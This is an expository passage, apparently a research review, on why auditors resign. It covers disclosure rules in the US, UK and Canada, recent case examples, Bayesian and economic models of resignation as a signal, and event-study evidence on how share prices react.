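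The client has to agree to the conversation because its auditor owes it confidentiality. The Auditing Standards Board, which writes the rules for audits of US private companies, kept this condition when it proposed to strengthen its own rule on these conversations (ASB, 2021). The new auditor would still have to ask management to let the old one answer fully. If management agreed, the new auditor would have to ask the old one specifically about suspected fraud and suspected violations of laws and regulations. The board considered this similar to the PCAOB's approach.

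Management can therefore block the answers, but a refusal gives the new firm a reason to be careful. If the answers concern a disagreement, Item 304 also requires the company to disclose any limit it placed on them.

Investors don't hear this conversation and can only guess what was said from what happens next. When a company goes months without naming a new auditor, several firms may have asked their questions and turned the work down, or the company may just be small, badly organized and unable to pay much.

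### Taking back an opinion

A resignation leaves the auditor's earlier opinions in place. If Pell had signed a clean opinion in March and resigned in August because it no longer trusted Harrow's managers, investors could still read the March opinion, even though that opinion relied partly on what those managers had told Pell.

An auditor can withdraw an opinion if it learns of facts that existed when it signed and would have changed its report. Under the PCAOB's AS 2905, it first asks the company to tell the people who rely on the accounts. If the company refuses, the auditor informs the directors, then tells regulators and anyone it knows is relying on its report to stop relying on it. The auditor doesn't know who most shareholders are, so they usually find out from the company's notice under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K.

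A withdrawn opinion gives outsiders much more specific information than a resignation. It identifies the years and accounts they should stop relying on, and it rules out a fee dispute or staff shortage as the reason. But if the company has not cooperated and the auditor couldn't complete its inquiries, AS 2905 lets the auditor leave out the details and say only that it has information which, if true, means nobody should rely on its report.

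### The British statement and the Canadian package

British law lets a departing auditor give its reasons without waiting for the company to publish a claim that the auditor can dispute. Under section 519 of the Companies Act 2006, the auditor sends the company a statement of its reasons for leaving and anything connected with its departure that shareholders or creditors ought to know. If there is anything they ought to know, the company must send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court for permission to withhold it.

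Most of these statements are probably routine. In July 2026, the media company Digitalbox ran an ordinary tender for its audit and picked Cooper Parry as its preferred new auditor, so its existing auditor, HaysMac, resigned. In *Change of auditor*, Digitalbox reported that HaysMac had confirmed there were no circumstances that shareholders or creditors needed to know about.

Canada's system is closer to the American one. Under National Instrument 51-102, the rule on listed companies' continuing disclosures, the company writes a notice of the change that covers any "reportable events," much as under Item 304. It files the notice with letters from the former auditor and the successor. Boron One (2026), a small mining company, announced in August that it had filed such a package after its auditor, Smythe, resigned. Canada requires the successor's letter, which is optional in the US, even though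 the successor did not do the earlier audits and will often have little to add about them.

Canadian companies sometimes disclose whose idea an auditor's resignation was. IT Business Net's *AmeriTrust Announces Change of Auditor* (2026) reproduces a November statement in which AmeriTrust, a car-finance company, said its auditor had resigned "at the request of the Company." AmeriTrust appointed RSM Canada on the same day. This looks like a dismissal in substance, but an American investor who saw only the word "resigned" could easily have thought the auditor had chosen to leave.

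BYT Holdings (2026), a Singapore-based engineering company listed in Canada, announced on December 1 that its auditor, HML, had resigned "on its own initiative" on November 6. BYT had not yet found a successor. The announcement referred to "the matters identified therein" without having mentioned any document or any matters, so investors would have to look for an explanation in the reporting package, which BYT was still preparing. The company had been in difficulty since at least April, when it warned that its 2025 accounts would be late because it needed to find an auditor registered in Canada. HML might have found something wrong, or its resignation might be one more episode in a long struggle to get an audit done.

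### Crowe's resignation from Quantum Data Energy

The British system depends on the auditor being willing to explain itself. Crowe UK resigned as auditor of Quantum Data Energy, a London-listed company, on April 28, 2026, two business days before the company's annual accounts were due. Crowe gave reasons, but the company rejected them in *Company’s Response to Former Auditor Resignation*, published on June 18, calling them "vague and expressed in hedged terms". The company had asked Crowe for details and says it received none.

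The company has an interest in making its former auditor look unreasonable, and its description of Crowe's reasons is hard to judge because it did not repeat them in the June statement. It did say that Crowe's lead partner had sent emails on April 23 about continuing the audit and scheduling a final meeting with the audit committee for the following week. It also said that no one at Crowe had warned the committee, the board or management that the firm might resign, and that Crowe remained the auditor of Quantum's subsidiaries and project companies.

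If the emails are as Quantum describes them, something changed in five days. Crowe may have found a problem late in the audit, or more senior people at the firm may have overruled the partner. Keeping the subsidiaries as clients seems odd if Crowe had lost all trust in the people running the group, but its concern could have been limited to the parent company. Quantum pointed to another possible explanation, which was that Crowe was itself facing fines, sanctions and court cases. A firm in that position might want to drop a risky client, and it might have become more careful for good reason.

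Quantum was also considering legal action against Crowe, which could explain the hedging. An auditor with strong suspicions and incomplete evidence has good reason to choose words it can defend in court, and those words may be of little use to a shareholder. But an auditor that had no serious concern and simply wanted to leave might write something equally vague.

The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, and Quantum's new auditor were better informed than shareholders. According to the company, both considered Crowe's reasons and Quantum's detailed replies before clearing the new appointment. This is mildly reassuring, since a firm that found the reasons alarming could have refused the work. It doesn't show that the accounts were right. In June the new auditor had not finished auditing them, and trading in the shares was still suspended.

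Ernst & Young's letter to Super Micro also gave few facts, but it used the wording of a listed reportable event, so readers could tell that the firm had stopped relying on management. Crowe could choose its own words, and if Quantum described them fairly, Quantum's shareholders couldn't tell whether Crowe distrusted the managers, lacked evidence for some of the figures or had decided that the client was no longer worth the risk.

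## Why would a resignation tell outsiders anything?

Quantum's shareholders had trouble interpreting Crowe's resignation partly because auditors also resign from sound companies. A resignation is evidence of trouble only if auditors leave troubled clients more often than sound ones. If they resigned from 10 percent of each, hearing about a resignation would not help an investor judge whether the client was in trouble.

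### From a resignation to a probability

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more often a signal occurs when there is trouble than when there is none. Suppose that 5 percent of companies are hiding a material misstatement, and that in a given year auditors resign from 6 percent of those companies and 1 percent of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 6. With these invented rates, 10,000 companies would divide up as follows:

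| | Auditor resigns | Auditor stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a misstatement | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Sound accounts | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| All | 125 | 9,875 | 10,000 |

Of the 125 companies whose auditors resign, 30 are hiding a misstatement, which is 24 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer without the table. In its odds form, it is:

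odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Before the resignation, the odds of a misstatement are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 6 gives 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6 in 25, or 24 percent. The investor should now consider a misstatement almost five times as likely as before, but still think the accounts are probably sound.

An auditor that stays offers very little reassurance. In the example, 470 of the 500 misstating companies keep their auditor, so the chance of a misstatement at a company whose auditor stays falls only from 5 percent to 4.8 percent.

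The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If 20 percent of companies in an industry hide a misstatement, the same resignation raises the probability of one to 60 percent. If only 1 percent do, the probability rises to about 6 percent. The auditor's identity also affects the starting probability. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, argue that readers use an audit firm's brand name to revise their estimate of the chance of a material error in the accounts, because some firms' tests are more likely to catch one.

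Disclosure can help investors tell which resignations are strong signals and which are weak. Suppose 20 of the 30 auditors who leave misstating companies have told the client that they no longer trust management, but only 5 of the 95 who leave sound companies have. The chance of a misstatement is then 80 percent after a resignation with that warning, which has a likelihood ratio of 76, and 10 percent after a resignation without it. This is the practical case for Item 304's list of reportable events, since an investor who knows only that an auditor resigned has to treat all 125 departures alike.

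Readers may not make these distinctions even when they can. Schneider (2015) used five versions of a questionnaire that varied whether a company had changed auditors and why (*Does information about auditor switches affect investing decisions?*). Participants rated the investment as riskier after a change and put in marginally less money, but they didn't treat resignations significantly differently from dismissals, and a disclosed disagreement had no effect. This is weak evidence about markets, because people filling in a questionnaire may be less careful than investors with money at stake.

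### What an auditor gives up by leaving

Economists call an action a costly signal when its drawbacks would usually deter anyone without a good reason to take it. An auditor that resigns loses the client's fees, and the client may dispute the auditor's account in public or consider suing, as Quantum did.

The fees an auditor loses by resigning can be worth more than they look. In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo argued that an audit firm invests in each new client and recovers the money later. Simunic and Stein explain that her model assumes auditing a particular company gets cheaper with experience and that firms compete for new clients. Competition pushes the first year's fee below cost, a practice known as "low-balling." In later years the auditor charges more than the work costs. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent, and the auditor loses it if the relationship ends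 early.

For example, a firm's first audit of a company might cost it $500,000, and each later audit $400,000. Changing auditors is inconvenient for the company too, so the firm can charge $450,000 in later years without losing the client. If it expects to stay for five years, it can bid as little as $300,000 for the first audit and still break even, ignoring interest. If it resigns after the second year, it has recovered only $50,000 of the $200,000 it lost on the first audit.

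The client can use this as leverage, because an auditor with $150,000 still to recover has a reason to accept doubtful accounts. DeAngelo argued that the auditor's other clients act as a "collateral bond," since it could lose them too if anyone discovered that it had given in. Suppose a firm has ten equally valuable clients and one threatens to leave unless it gets its way. Refusing would lose the firm that one client, while giving in would lose it all ten if anyone found out, and none otherwise. Giving in therefore pays only if the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. For a firm with 100 such clients, the chance would have to be below 1 percent.

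DeAngelo concluded that larger firms should be more independent. In *Audit Quality*, Arruñada (2000) similarly treats having fee income spread across clients as the key private incentive for good auditing. A small firm that depends on one client has little other fee income to lose.

The model is about whether an auditor gives in, but it also has implications for resignations. The prospect of future fees makes a resignation more informative by discouraging auditors from leaving sound clients over trifles, but less informative by discouraging them from leaving troubled ones. If leaving both kinds of client cost the same, resignations would be rarer, but the likelihood ratio wouldn't necessarily rise. It rises if leaving a troubled client costs the auditor less, which is often the case because a company that may soon collapse or land its auditor in court is unlikely to provide many years of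 profitable fees.

Simunic and Stein had doubts about the model's foundations. When they wrote, nobody had shown empirically that auditors have a significant learning curve, and they found the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering an error "very vague." Later theoretical work by Magee and Tseng (1990), as summarized in *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019), found that the value of keeping a client endangers independence only under limited circumstances.

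*Client Influence and Auditor Independence Revisited* found that, among risky clients, auditors were more likely to resign from those that mattered most to the local office. This doesn't fit a simple story in which auditors give in to their best-paying clients. The pattern held for audit firms outside the largest group, for smaller offices and for auditors that didn't specialize in the client's industry. Fox School of Business' *A balancing act*, an account of the research, gives the example of a small office in Oklahoma with one client that pays much more than the others, which can either give in to that client or resign. The researchers speculate that offices without good internal safeguards resign because they don't trust themselves to resist. If so, a resignation could reflect a weakness at the auditor as well as a problem at the client.

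DeAngelo's argument also suggests that an auditor should become stricter once it has no future fees to protect. Aier, Jones and colleagues found that in the last year of an engagement, outgoing auditors charged higher fees and issued more going-concern opinions and more adverse opinions on internal controls. They concluded that these auditors were less likely to yield to pressure. But the pattern could also arise partly because a strict opinion gives a company a reason to look for another auditor, and because a company in decline is more likely to receive a strict opinion and to lose its auditor.

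### What an auditor gains by leaving

Resigning also gives the auditor some protection. If a client's accounts turn out to be false, investors may sue the firm that approved them, and a firm that has left can't be sued over opinions it never gave. But its earlier opinions stand, so an auditor that fears it has already approved false accounts can't remove the risk of being sued over them by resigning.

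This self-interest makes a resignation easier to believe in one respect, because outsiders need only think that the auditor would rather not be sued, not that it is public-spirited. But an auditor protecting itself may leave on fairly weak suspicion.

The auditor with $150,000 still to recover might expect lawsuits to cost it $1.5 million if the accounts prove false. If it compares only these two sums, it should resign once it puts the chance of a hidden misstatement above 10 percent. Nine out of ten clients at that threshold would be sound. If resigning cost the auditor $750,000 instead, it would wait until it put the chance above 50 percent. Investors would see fewer resignations, but each would be a stronger warning.

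### Why not charge more?

An auditor that sees a 10 percent chance of losing $1.5 million could stay and ask for another $150,000 in fees. Auditors do charge more for difficult work, so a theory of resignation has to explain why a higher fee sometimes isn't enough. *A theory of auditor resignation* (Bockus and Gigler, 1998) addresses the case of an auditor that cannot price a client's risk.

This can happen because of a problem similar to one in insurance. Suppose 100 clients look equally suspicious to their auditors, and 10 of them are hiding something. Each of those 10 will cost its auditor $1.5 million, so charging every client an extra $150,000 would cover the losses. But the sound clients know they're sound, and half of them switch to another firm instead of paying. The same losses now fall on 55 clients, so the extra fee has to rise to about $273,000. More sound clients leave, and the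 fee rises again. Eventually, only the clients that are hiding something are willing to pay.

An auditor in this position can resign without having found anything wrong. It may know only that, at any fee a harmless client would accept, it can't tell that client from a dangerous one. On this reasoning, resignations should be most common where clients are hardest for both outsiders and auditors to judge, and some of the companies that lose their auditors will be innocent.

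A little evidence suggests that auditors don't simply add a charge for risk. *Auditors’ response to corporate fraud* (2021) found that after a company disclosed fraud, average audit fees rose because auditors worked more hours, not because they charged a higher premium. But by then the fraud was public, so this isn't a direct test of how auditors price a risk they can't see.

Private information can also lead a company to change auditors without anyone resigning. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* (Deng, Li and Zhou) models a company that invites bids for its audit. The current auditor knows how costly or risky the company is to audit, but the rival doesn't. Suppose half of all companies cost $400,000 to audit and half cost $600,000. A rival that always bid the average, $500,000, would lose the cheaper companies to auditors that could profitably bid less, and would win the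 expensive ones at a loss. This is the "winner's curse," in which the least informed bidder tends to win the contracts that lose money. A sensible rival bids more cautiously, but in the model costly clients are still more likely to switch.

The companies that switch in this model pay less on average and are more likely to receive a favorable report, because the new auditor is more likely to miss a problem. None of them is looking for a lenient auditor, though an outsider would probably take the switch for opinion shopping. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* analyzes a similar auction in which even the company doesn't know how weak its own controls are. The company accepts the lowest bid. When that means switching auditors, investors infer that the controls are more likely to be poor and demand a larger share of the company's project in return for their money.

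A US filing would probably call that departure a dismissal, since the company chose a cheaper bid. So if these models are right, some dismissals carry the same kind of information as resignations, even when nobody disguises the reason for the departure.

### The opinion that came before

In *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, Siew Hong Teoh (1992) modeled companies that can replace their auditor and argued that the meaning of a switch depends on the opinion that preceded it. The model assumes that managers know more than investors, that switching is costly and that the new auditor will form its own view. If a company pays to change auditors after a clean opinion, investors may suspect that it expects a worse opinion next year. A company with a qualified opinion has more reason to pay for a new auditor if it believes the old one was wrong.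 If it knows the old one was right, it can expect the new one to agree.

A switch can therefore be good news. Ha similarly argues in *The information content of auditor switches* that some changes signal managers' confidence in their company's future, and that researchers should separate companies by their earlier opinion and financial condition. The argument is weaker if the company can find a more lenient auditor, because then even a company that deserved its bad opinion would gain by switching.

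Teoh's reasoning depends on the client's confidence, so it applies less well to resignations, where the auditor makes the decision. The auditor's earlier opinion still matters, though. If an auditor gives a clean opinion in March and resigns in August, it may have learned something in between that investors don't know. If its March report already expressed doubt that the company would survive, investors can see a good reason for the resignation and have less cause to suspect a hidden one.

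### Are auditors just re-sorting their clients?

Auditors may also resign for the less dramatic reason that a client no longer matches the kind of company they audit. Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, found support for both this explanation and the idea that auditors leave clients that expose them to lawsuits. The mismatches seemed to come mainly from changes at the auditor, such as a move toward a different type of client, and not from changes at the company. Dropped clients were more likely to hire a small auditor the riskier they were and the worse they had matched a large one.

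An auditor may resign because a client is likely to be sued, without having discovered anything wrong. A biotechnology company with a volatile share price can attract lawsuits even if its accounts are perfect, and a large audit firm that no longer wants such clients may drop it. Investors already know that the share price is volatile. Shu found that prices fell after resignations, by amounts that varied with litigation risk, but the fall alone doesn't show that the auditor knew about a hidden misstatement.

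Re-sorting can make resignations look more informative than they are. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 companies are visibly in financial distress. Of these, 200 hide a misstatement, as do 300 of the 9,000 healthy companies. Auditors resign from 10 percent of the distressed companies and 1 percent of the healthy ones, but within each group they can't tell which accounts are false. Of the 190 companies whose auditors resign, 23 have misstatements. That is 12 percent, compared with 5 percent of all companies, so a researcher who ignored distress would conclude that resignations are a warning. But an investor who could see that a company was in distress would already put the chance of a misstatement at 20 percent, and the resignation would not change that estimate.

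The likelihood ratio that matters to an investor therefore compares companies that look the same from outside. Here it is 1 within each group, although it is about 2.6 across the whole market.

Investors could still learn something about the next audit from re-sorting. If a company moves from a large firm to a small one, DeAngelo's argument implies that its new auditor has less to lose by giving in. Investors would then have reason to rely a little less on the new accounts, even if the old ones are fine.

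*Auditor resignation and risk factors* (2015) concluded that auditors consider not only the risk of a lawsuit but also the risk that their audit will miss a problem and the risk that the client's business will fail. These risks are hard to separate. Scholz (2003), in *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation Experience*, studied the computer industry from 1988 to 1995 and noted that some of the traits that make a client likely to cause lawsuits also make its audit unprofitable. A researcher who sees an auditor leave such a client can't easily tell whether the auditor feared a lawsuit or was losing money on the work.

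### What evidence could separate the explanations?

The most direct test would match companies on everything investors could see before the resignation, then check whether those whose auditor resigned later turned out to have more hidden errors. That difference should remain if the auditors were acting on private knowledge, and mostly disappear if they were dropping clients because of visible risk. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* found that a restatement greatly raises the odds of a later resignation, especially if the restatement involved fraud or turned a profit into a loss. A resignation that follows a restatement may therefore be a reaction to what is already public, so researchers should compare the company with others that have also just restated.

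Auditors examine a company's books, so if they resign because of what they privately know, their resignations should be linked more closely to accounting fraud than to other misconduct. Auditors who were simply avoiding disreputable clients would leave tax cheats and embezzlers too. *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?* (Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 6,000 very small Swedish companies and checked whether their board members or chief executives were suspected or convicted of economic crimes. Auditor resignations were associated with accounting fraud but not consistently with tax fraud or other frauds. Every company in the sample had gone bankrupt, so the difference between failing and healthy companies can't explain the result.

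This is fairly good evidence that some auditors know about problems at the companies they leave. The association was stronger in smaller towns, where the researchers suggest an auditor is likely to know more about the owner and the business. But Swedish auditors must report suspected crimes to the authorities, so an auditor who resigned could also have caused the suspicion that the researchers counted. And the frauds at these companies were often crude, such as leaving transactions out of the books or not keeping books at all. An auditor of a large listed company may have much more trouble spotting a misstatement that managers have carefully hidden.

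Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues (2005), in *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms’ financial reporting?*, examined 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998, looking at both the clients the auditors left and those they kept. If an auditor resigns because of what it found in one company's books, investors learn mainly about that company. If it is tightening its standards for all clients, investors also learn that the remaining clients met those standards.

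A cleaner comparison would use audit firms that stop auditing listed companies altogether. Their listed clients lose their auditor whether or not anything is wrong, so they provide a baseline for departures that carry no private information. If similar clients that auditors dropped individually turned out to have no more hidden misstatements than this baseline, it would be hard to argue that the auditors left because of something they knew.

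## Do share prices fall when an auditor resigns?

Share prices fall a little on average when an auditor resigns, though the studies disagree. The clearest falls are at companies that also disclose a specific problem. Researchers study share prices because investors can sell within minutes of reading a Form 8-K, while a hidden error can take years to surface. But a price fall only shows what investors believe about a resignation, and they can be wrong.

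The size of the fall should depend on how much the resignation raises investors' estimate of the chance of a misstatement. Suppose a misstatement, once discovered, would take 20 percent off a company's share price. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 companies, a resignation raised the chance of a misstatement from 5 to 24 percent, which should lower the price by about 3.8 percent. When the auditor also warned that it no longer trusted management, the chance rose to 80 percent, so the price should fall by about 15 percent. When the auditor gave no such warning, the chance rose only to 10 percent, so the price should fall by about 1 percent, which is hard to detect in a share that moves 2 or 3 percent on an ordinary day.

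### How an event study works

An event study estimates how a share would have performed without a piece of news and compares this with what it did. The researcher picks an event date, usually the day the company files its 8-K. Using daily returns from an earlier period, the researcher then fits a straight line between the share's returns and the market's, called the market model:

expected return = α + β × market return

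Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the part of the actual return that the line doesn't predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days around the event to get a cumulative abnormal return. In *Modeling Market Reactions to Auditor Changes Using Variable Selection Algorithms*, Holowczak, Louton and colleagues (2019) used a window from three days before the filing to three days after. They estimated the line over 180 days and required at least 130 days of returns. They also left a 16-day gap before the event, which helps keep rumors about the departure from affecting the estimate of normal returns.

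Harrow Valve, the invented company whose auditor resigned on Monday, August 3, 2026, filed its 8-K that Friday. Suppose its α is zero and its β is 1.2, and the researcher uses a three-day window.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu., Aug. 6 | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.4% | −1.0% |
| Fri., Aug. 7 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
| Mon., Aug. 10 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.7% | +0.5% |
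| Total | | | | −3.5% |

Harrow's cumulative abnormal return is −3.5 percent, but this could easily be chance. If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal returns, a measure of their typical size, is 2.5 percent, then over three days it is 2.5 × √3, or about 4.3 percent. Researchers therefore average many companies and calculate a t-statistic:

t = average cumulative abnormal return ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of companies)

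Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if t is above about 2 or below about −2, which would happen roughly one time in 20 if the news had no effect. If companies like Harrow fall by 1 percent on average, a sample of 25 gives a t of about −1.2, which is not significant. A sample of 400 gives −4.6, which is very unlikely to occur by chance.

### Early studies of disagreements and resignations

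The SEC issued its final rules on disclosing disagreements in 1978, and researchers soon tested whether investors reacted to them. Fried and Schiff (1981) compared companies that changed auditors with matched companies that did not. Share prices seemed to fall around the time of a change, for reasons that were hard to interpret, but the results didn't support the SEC's requirement that companies describe their disagreements. Smith and Nichols (1982), in *A market test of investor reaction to disagreements*, studied disclosures of disagreements and found a significant fall in share prices in the week the company filed its 8-K.

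Wells and Loudder studied resignations specifically, at 86 companies from 1988 to 1991. Their summary in the American Accounting Association's *Contents of Auditing* (1997) reports that share prices fell when the companies released their 8-Ks, which suggests that the resignations surprised investors. Most of the companies gave no reason, but Wells and Loudder thought investors might have inferred one, probably from the reasons for resigning listed in auditors' professional standards. They found no such fall for auditor changes in general, according to *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018).

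An average across all auditor changes can hide reactions in opposite directions. In Teoh's *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, a switch can be good or bad news depending on the earlier audit opinion. If that is right, a study that pooled the two kinds might find an average near zero even if investors reacted to every switch. *The shareholder wealth effects of auditor changes and auditor opinions*, by Stunda and Pacini, separated companies by opinion. Among those with clean opinions, it found no difference in investors' reactions between companies that had switched auditors and those that hadn't. But it measured reactions to unexpected earnings, so it doesn't show how investors responded to the 8-K itself.

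### Does the label matter, or the reason?

Beneish and colleagues examined 109 auditor resignations. In about a quarter of them, the company also disclosed a disagreement over accounting treatment or the adequacy of its internal controls, and those companies had negative abnormal returns. The other resignations were "unexplained," and the researchers found no price effect for them. They concluded that investors learn nothing from a resignation by itself.

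This might also explain Wells and Loudder's result. If share prices fall by 6 percent at a quarter of companies and don't move at the rest, the average fall is 1.5 percent. A researcher who looked only at the average could conclude that resignations in general lower share prices.

The finding of no effect for unexplained resignations doesn't rule out a small effect, because there were only about 82 such resignations. If those companies' shares were as volatile as Harrow's, a study of three-day returns couldn't reliably distinguish a fall of less than about 0.9 percent from chance. A study of this size would miss a 1 percent fall almost half the time, and 1 percent is the fall expected after a resignation without a warning.

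Beneish and colleagues also found that, around resignations reported in the media, share prices rose for the auditor's other poorly performing clients in the same industry as the company it left. Investors may have been reassured about these risky clients because the auditor kept them. This is a little hard to reconcile with the finding on unexplained resignations, because if keeping a client is good news, dropping one should be bad news. Perhaps investors already thought worse of the company the auditor left.

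*Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) examined 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996, of which 118 involved reportable events. The average cumulative abnormal return around the filings that disclosed these events was −2.75 percent over three days and −5.53 percent over seven. These average declines are much smaller than the fall in Super Micro's shares when Ernst & Young's resignation became public.

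The result held when the researchers controlled for resignations and disagreements disclosed at the same time. Investors also reacted more to reportable events about reliability than to those about weak internal controls. That makes sense, because an auditor that can't rely on management has reason to doubt much of its evidence.

Investors may have paid more attention to stated reasons over time. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found that prices fell in response to reportable events in 8-Ks in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They inferred that investors no longer assumed every resignation was bad news and instead used the specific reasons in the filing.

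In a broader sample of auditor changes, a resignation by itself made little difference to share returns. Holowczak and colleagues tested models from earlier studies on 1,133 changes between January 2001 and May 2018. In the two models that included resignations, companies whose auditor resigned had returns 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than other companies changing auditors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates make it unlikely that resignations lowered returns by much more than 1 percentage point relative to other changes.

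That comparison doesn't show that investors ignore resignations, because the baseline is other companies that also lost their auditor. If some reported dismissals are really resignations, the companies' own labels will separate the two groups poorly.

### Timing, and the auditor's own words

The timing of an auditor's departure can also inform investors. In *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork*, Kim, Mande and Son (2023) examined auditor changes between a company's fiscal year-end and the date of the audit report, when the audit is normally underway. About 10 percent of auditor changes from 2003 to 2017 fell in this period. Abnormal returns around these were more negative than around changes at other times of year.

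Yet these companies disclosed fewer adverse events in their 8-Ks than the others did, so investors were probably not reacting only to the text of the filing. They may have understood that neither side changes auditors in February without a pressing reason, or they may have been reacting to other bad news from companies already in difficulty.

*Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* (Her, Howard and Son, 2019) classifies auditor changes from 2003 to 2014 by when they happened. A change was "planned" if it came between the audit report and the shareholders' meeting, and "abrupt" if it came at any other time. Investors treated abrupt changes as riskier, and those changes were more likely to be resignations. Investors can check the timing of a change without trusting how the company labels or explains it.

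The effect of the former auditor's letter is harder to establish because the US studies described here date the event from the departure, the company's filing or a media report rather than from the letter. Since the letter can arrive days after the 8-K, researchers could treat its filing as a separate event and compare letters that agree with the company's account with letters that dispute it. If investors pay attention to the letter, prices should move more when it disputes the company's account.

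The closest evidence comes from Britain, where the auditor writes its own statement instead of replying to the company's. *The market reaction to auditor resignations* (Dunn, Hillier and Marshall, 1999) found that prices fell on the date of the auditor's letter, even though very few letters mentioned a problem. *Resignation or Abdication* (Dunn and Stewart, 1999) looked at 340 British resignations and likewise found that in nearly all of them the auditor stated that there was nothing to report.

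So British investors seem to have reacted to the resignation itself, a reaction Beneish and colleagues did not find in the US. The size of the fall was related to the size of the audit firm, so which firm left may have mattered more than what it wrote in its letter. But a few alarming letters could still have caused much of the average fall.

The date of the fall is also odd, since shareholders may not see the letter on the day the auditor signs it. The company may have announced the resignation immediately, or people who knew about it may have traded before everyone else.

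### Why the results conflict

The 13 price studies that Holowczak and colleagues list range in size from 50 to 3,355 auditor changes. Eight of them report how much of the variation in returns their models explained. In seven, the figure was between about 2 and 8 percent. The eighth, a 1994 study by Klock, reports 28 percent, but it had the smallest sample, with only 50 companies. With so few companies, a model can fit a few unusual price moves that would not recur in another sample. When Holowczak and colleagues applied four earlier models to their own data, the models explained at most 1 percent of the variation.

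Companies also rarely announce an auditor's departure without other news. In January 2012, the bank holding company Suffolk Bancorp dismissed Grant Thornton before the audit of its 2011 accounts was finished. It disclosed a disagreement about part of its allowance for bad loans but said this was not the reason for the dismissal, as Kim and colleagues recount. Investors who sold on the day of the announcement might have been worried about the loans, the missing audit opinion or the bank's explanation, but an event study measures only the combined effect on the share price.

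The choice of a new auditor also seems to affect the share price, which makes the effect of a resignation harder to measure. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, noted that earlier researchers had been unable to study an auditor's departure separately from the choice of a new one. In Holowczak and colleagues' data, each step up in the auditor's size class, such as from a mid-sized firm to the Big Four, went with a return 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points higher than a move within the same class. A resignation followed by a move to a larger class of auditor could therefore produce no fall at all.

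Investors' views of smaller auditors have also changed, so studies from different decades could disagree and both be right. Chang, Cheng and Reichelt (2010), in *Market reaction to auditor switching from big 4 to third-tier small accounting*, found that the market reaction when a company left a Big Four auditor for a small firm became relatively more positive after regulatory changes in the 2000s, including PCAOB inspections and the shorter 8-K deadline. They thought that by then more companies were switching for better service and fewer for a lower fee.

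Investors may learn about the departure before the event window opens. Harrow's auditor resigned on Monday, but even a window that opens three days before the company's filing would start on Tuesday. If Harrow's finance staff told friends on Monday and the price fell that afternoon, the study would not capture the drop.

These problems are worse for small companies' shares, and most US resignations are by small auditors, which tend to have small clients. Some of these shares go days without trading. If Harrow's shares didn't trade between Thursday and the following Wednesday, a three-day window would show no reaction, however bad the news was. Shares that do trade can also give misleading returns. If buyers offer $1.90 and sellers ask $2.10, a trade at $2.10 followed by one at $1.90 looks like a 9.5 percent fall, even if there was no news.

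Suppose the daily abnormal returns of such shares have a standard deviation of 5 percent, twice Harrow's. With 86 companies, the number in Wells and Loudder's sample, the average fall over three days would have to be about 1.8 percent to be statistically significant. If the shares were only as volatile as Harrow's, a fall of 0.9 percent would be enough.

Researchers can avoid these shares by requiring more complete data, but the results then apply to a different set of companies. Holowczak and colleagues started with 6,942 auditor changes and kept 1,133 after excluding former clients of Arthur Andersen and companies without the necessary financial and price data. Small companies, where resignations are most common, are also the most likely to have gaps in their records, so the final sample probably underrepresents them.

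The size of the fall can also depend on who owns the firm. Khalil, Cohen and Trompeter (2011), whose abstract appears in ScienceGate's *auditor resignation*, studied US resignations from 2004 to 2008 and found less negative abnormal returns at family firms than at other firms. A sample with many family firms would therefore tend to show a smaller average fall.

### Falls that begin before the filing

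Choi and colleagues used a wider window because they thought short ones missed part of the reaction. They found that share prices began to fall 60 days before the resignation announcement and kept falling for at least 30 days after it. This suggests that a study of only the days around the 8-K captures a small part of the decline.

The decline beforehand can happen without leaks. If a company loses a major customer in June, its shares may start falling, its managers may come under pressure to inflate sales, and its auditor may resign in August. The lost customer would then have caused both the price fall and the resignation. A shared cause like this is more likely over 60 days than over three, because more can happen to a company in that time.

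Long windows also magnify errors in the expected return. If the market model overstates a share's normal return by 0.05 percentage points a day, that adds a false fall of 0.15 points over three days and about 4.5 points over 91. The model's estimate may be poor for a company whose business has recently deteriorated. Random movements also accumulate over longer windows. For Harrow, the standard deviation would rise from about 4 percent over three days to about 24 percent over 91.

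The fall after the announcement is more interesting, because by then everyone can read the 8-K. Investors might react slowly to a short filing full of standard phrases, especially at a company that few analysts follow. *Why the going-concern anomaly* (2013) discusses a similar case, US companies whose auditor expressed doubt about their survival for the first time. Earlier research had found an abnormal return of about −14 percent over the 12 months after this public warning. Another possible explanation is that companies that lose their auditor keep producing bad news, such as late accounts or a restatement, and investors react promptly to each item.

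### False accounts, or the cost of having no auditor?

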